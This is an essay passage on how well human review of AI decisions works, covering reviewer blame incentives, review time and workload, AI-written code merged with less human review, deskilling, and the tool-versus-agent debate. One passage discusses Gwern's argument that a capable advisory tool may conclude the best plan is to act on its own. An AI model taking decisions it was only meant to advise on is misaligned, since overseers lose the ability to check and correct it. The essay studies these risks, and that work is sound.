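The effect on a careful reviewer is easy to calculate. Suppose he thinks there is a probability *p* that the suggestion is wrong. If he follows it and it is wrong, he suffers blame *F*. If he overrides it and it was right, he suffers blame *V*. To minimise the blame he expects, he should override only when

*p* > *V*/(*V* + *F*).

If he would suffer equally for wrongly overriding a suggestion and wrongly accepting one, he overrides whenever the suggestion is more likely wrong than right. If he would suffer three times as much for a wrong override, he overrides only when he is at least 75 per cent sure the suggestion is wrong. So in ten claims where he correctly judges that the suggestion is 60 per cent likely to be wrong, he accepts all ten suggestions and makes about six mistakes, when overriding them all would have produced about four. He has the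 authority to decide, has read the files and doesn't trust the machine too much, but he accepts the suggestions to protect himself, as the Polish job-centre clerks did.

Training him to resist automation bias won't change this, but changing *V* and *F* might. The council could judge an override by what he knew at the time and investigate accepted suggestions as often as rejected ones. It could also promise in writing to back staff who override in good faith. In court, a hospital could show the jury how often its AI raises false alarms, which seems to help.

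The records used to measure how well review works also increase the risk of blame. If the caseworker enters his own answer before he sees the system's, the office has proof of each time he disagreed with the system and it turned out to be right. A hospital's lawyers might prefer not to keep such records, but without them the hospital would find it harder to explain a mistake to the patient. The council should keep them and use them to judge the team's performance, not to discipline individuals for honest errors. It should also give the woman the record of her own claim when she asks.

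## Does advice stay advice as systems improve?

Fear of blame can stop a reviewer from overriding advice even when he has time to check it. As systems spread and improve, he may lose that time too. Suppose a national benefits agency adopts the council's system, which produces 10,000 suggestions a day. If its ten reviewers each work eight hours, they have about 29 seconds per case. If a proper review takes six minutes, they can properly review only 800 cases a day, and the other 9,200 would go out more or less as the system suggested. Reviewing every case properly would take 125 reviewers.

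Better software also makes reviewers harder to justify. If the system is wrong in one case in ten and a reviewer catches half of its errors, he corrects one for every 20 cases he reads, which takes him two hours. If the system is wrong in one case in 1,000, each correction takes 2,000 cases, or five working weeks. The real figure would probably be higher, since people miss more errors when errors are rare. A manager could reasonably argue for reviewing less.

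In a set of slides called *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans assumed that a person's judgement gets worse as she monitors more situations. She therefore oversees the machine when there are few situations, but the machine has real authority when there are many. In a related paper with the same title, Gans, Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb show that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved those decisions.

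### When AI writes the code

Software companies already have this problem. To change a product's code, a programmer submits a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company roughly reached the goal in the tenth month, by which time AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests.

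The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Reviewed with a comment that a person wrote | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 per cent | 84 per cent |
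| Merged | 91 per cent | 85 per cent |

People were reviewing more code than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start of the study, there were 310 by the end. The number that got a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that got no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, so the figures don't measure rubber-stamping. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

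The merge rate shows that most of the extra code went into the product, but it is little help in judging whether the code was good, because the review process used to decide what to merge had also changed. Reverts are more informative, since they undo changes already merged. Reverts per developer rose, but more slowly than pull requests, so they made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. That is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem and chooses to fix it that way. Neither rate would reveal code that works today but is hard to maintain in two years. So He and colleagues can't tell whether the company lost anything by reviewing less.

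This was one company, unusually keen on AI and with no limit on what its developers could spend on it. Still, a benefits agency might find out even less about its mistakes, because a wrongly refused claimant may just give up, while customers tend to complain about broken software. Using a second AI to check the first would help only where the two make different mistakes.

### Who should decide when the AI is good?

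An organisation could try to keep its reviewers interested by letting them have the last word. Athey and colleagues worked out when this benefits the organisation, using their model in which a better AI makes people investigate less. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability *E* and otherwise suggests nothing. An employee finds the answer with probability *e* and then prefers her own favourite option. The best option is worth 1 to the organisation, and her favourite is worth *α*. To the employee, the AI's choice is worth a fraction *β* of what her favourite is worth.

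The organisation first assigns the right to decide. The employee then chooses how hard to investigate, and whoever lacks the right reports what they found. If the employee decides, the organisation can expect

*eα* + (1 − *e*)*E*.

If the AI decides, it can expect

*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα*.

The first formula looks worse when the AI is good, because the employee's favourite replaces the organisation's. But she tries harder when she decides, so in the simplest version *e* is 1 − *βE* if she decides and only 1 − *E* if the AI does. The table gives the organisation's expected result in that version, with *α* at 0.9 and *β* at 0.5, and in one where investigating takes her twice as much effort, which halves *e*.

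| | Easy to investigate: she decides | Easy to investigate: AI decides | Costly to investigate: she decides | Costly to investigate: AI decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.900 | – | 0.450 | – |
| AI finds the answer half the time | 0.800 | 0.725 | 0.650 | 0.613 |
| AI finds it nine times in ten | 0.900 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.905 |

When investigating is easy, a mediocre AI does harm because the employee would have found the answer herself, and she tries less hard with the AI as a backstop. The organisation would do better to leave it switched off. When investigating is hard, the same AI helps, and the employee should keep the decision. In both cases the AI should take over the decision once *E* passes 0.875, so in this model the AI's advisory role ends when the system gets good enough.

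The gain from ending it is tiny, though. At 0.9 the organisation gets 0.909 or 0.905 instead of 0.900. A council with another reason to keep a caseworker in charge, such as giving claimants someone who can explain a refusal, would lose almost nothing by doing so.

In the model, an organisation may also do best by investing less in its AI than it could, so that the employee can't rely on it. It may even want what Athey and colleagues call an *antagonistic AI*, biased toward options the employee dislikes, so that she investigates to avoid them. This would be a terrible idea for a benefits office, because the bad suggestions she failed to catch would harm claimants. Planting fictional errors gives staff a reason to check the AI's suggestions without putting anyone's rent at risk.

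These results depend on generous assumptions. In the model, the basic AI either finds the right answer or gives none, whereas the council's system gives a confident score to a claim based on wages that stopped last month. Everyone in the model also knows how reliable the AI is. The employee works harder because she has a favourite option, but a caseworker on a fixed salary may have no favourite, and may care more about getting home on time or not being blamed. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their jobs. That seems the safest lesson to take from the model, because the right to make the final decision is by itself a weak incentive if nobody notices how well an employee uses it.

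### Forgetting how to do the job

A reviewer also needs the skill to check the system. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described industrial plants where the designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator's skills fade without use, but he needs them most when he takes over, because something unusual has gone wrong. Operators of a very reliable system may therefore need more training. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise a machine had learned the job by doing it by hand, which their successors won't have done.

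Pilots are the best-studied example. According to research Margondai and colleagues review, automation leaves pilots' hand-flying skills largely intact but weakens their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A caseworker in the same position would still know how to fill in the award form but might no longer notice that a tax record looks out of date.

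The evidence on AI is thinner. The best-known study is of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using such a system for some of their patients. After they began using it, they found at least one *adenoma*, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4 per cent before.

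Critics have raised serious objections, which Margondai and colleagues summarise. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The study didn't report how long doctors spent looking. Neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill.

The closest thing to a replication is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how many examinations found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

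| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 per cent | 39.5 per cent | 36.3 per cent |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent | 27.2 per cent |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the two studies measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss of skill might therefore be temporary.

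That is encouraging but far from conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range still includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent. The AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' unaided detection didn't decline after AI arrived, but the study ran for three years, and the doctors might have improved anyway in that time.

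Nobody has yet shown that AI advice causes a lasting loss of skill, and older tools give some grounds for optimism: reviews of classroom research found that calculators improved pupils' problem-solving. But the doctors in both colonoscopy studies had learned to find polyps without AI, so neither study tests Bainbridge's worry about successors who never learn the skill unaided. It would be better to study caseworkers who join in 2030 and have never decided a claim without a suggestion on the screen.

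### Tools and agents

Some people who worry about much more powerful systems have also argued that AI should only inform people. Holden Karnofsky, then running the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity working on the danger that a future AI might wipe out humanity. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he criticized the institute for assuming that such an AI would act on its own, and proposed building a *tool* instead of an *agent*.

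An agent and a tool both first calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action. A tool explains the calculation to a person, who can use it or ignore it. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but doesn't drive the car. He thought almost all software worked this way or easily could, and that a tool would have no reason to deceive its user. He expected a tool to be extraordinarily useful and much safer than an agent, even an agent whose designers had tried hard to give it good aims.

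He was right that the two steps are usually separable, but this also makes them easy to rejoin. The council's system does the same calculation whether it displays "refuse" or sends the letter, and a programmer could switch it from one to the other in an afternoon.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push people to let advisory systems make the decisions. He starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a claim takes six minutes of computing and six minutes of a caseworker's time. Making the software 100 times faster only cuts the total from 12 minutes to just over six. The caseworker now accounts for 99 per cent of that time, and removing him would make the process about 100 times faster again. So every improvement in the software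 increases the reward for removing the person.

In "advanced chess", a person and a computer play as a team, and the computer has gradually taken over more of the choice of moves. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the computer suggested moves and the person picked one. According to Gwern, by about 2007 the person's mistakes, sometimes just a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help by preparing openings.

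Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose what to look at, run experiments and gather better data. An agent can always decline to act, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a capable tool for the best plan, and the tool itself is the most effective resource available, the best plan may be to let it act. An agency that asked its system how to clear a backlog might well get that answer.

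The speed argument is strongest where a fraction of a second matters, as in share trading. A claimant who has waited three weeks for her records to match won't notice another six minutes, although the agency has to pay for that time. Chess is also unusually favourable to machines, since the rules are complete and every game has a clear result. The argument about better data mostly supports letting a system gather information. It can get more information if it's able to request a payslip, but it doesn't need the power to refuse anyone to do that.

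Karnofsky allowed for some of this. He suggested that a tool could collect data through a fixed set of safe actions, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. This is sensible, but it can also end an advisory arrangement without anyone proposing to, as people stop reviewing one step after another until they only sign off on the final result. Karnofsky also addressed the objection that people would build agents anyway in a race for power. He replied that anyone so reckless would ignore safety theory too, so society would need security measures to stop them.

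Gwern's essay has held up better as a forecast. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are making their systems more agent-like because users want it. In the software company, AI went from writing almost none of the pull requests to writing nearly all of them, and some then went through without a human reviewer. Karnofsky could still be right that tools are safer, since a safer product can lose to a more convenient one.

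### What might keep a person deciding

Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the move to agents, but expects pressure for that move to continue.

Liability gives a vendor a reason to leave decisions to its customers, and Workday says it does this. But the customer's formal approval may be enough to protect the vendor, and liability can also push people to defer to the AI. Mock jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI than on one who had made the same mistake as the AI. Liability also stops being an obstacle to letting the AI decide once a company is willing to accept it, and keeping a person involved then depends mostly on what that person costs. Doctronic reportedly insures its AI against malpractice, and British law will require a company to answer for how a self-driving car drives.

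Professional licensing is harder to corrupt, because a doctor who signs off carelessly can lose her livelihood. But it does not always stop the work from moving elsewhere. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking the images. In 900 people, the software correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and 90.7 per cent of those without it, which met the targets agreed with American regulators.

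Even where the profession keeps the decision, software can take over part of it. In a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women, radiologists still read every mammogram, but an AI score determined whether one or two of them read it. Their reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The software had gained authority over the radiologists' attention, and patients seem to have been better off. Giving a machine more authority isn't necessarily a failure of oversight, especially when someone has tested the change first.

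Customer demand can keep decisions with people or shift them to AI. Chess tournaments ban computer help because people want to watch people play, and most Americans in the Pew survey opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions. But patients may be glad to have AI renew a prescription at midnight for four dollars. Benefits claimants have little influence either way because they can't go elsewhere.

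Law is probably the strongest of these forces because it binds every competitor at once, so nobody gains by dropping the human reviewer first. But laws can change, as when the UK relaxed its rules on automated decisions in February 2026. A law that requires a human to decide also protects very little if the reviewer has no time to consider each case, as Cigna's reviews, at 1.2 seconds per refusal, suggest.

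Lawmakers can regulate review time directly. In 1987, newspapers reported that overworked American laboratory staff were missing cervical cancers. Congress passed a law the next year, and regulators used it to limit each person to 100 slides in 24 hours. Anyone who examines that many must take at least eight hours, or nearly five minutes per slide. A slide now counts as half toward the limit when software picks out the parts worth looking at and the examiner looks only at those.

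The benefits agency could work under a similar cap. At six minutes a case, each reviewer could sign at most 80 decisions a day, so ten could sign at most 800. If the agency wanted to issue 10,000 a day, it would have to hire 115 more reviewers or ask Parliament to let the system decide the rest.
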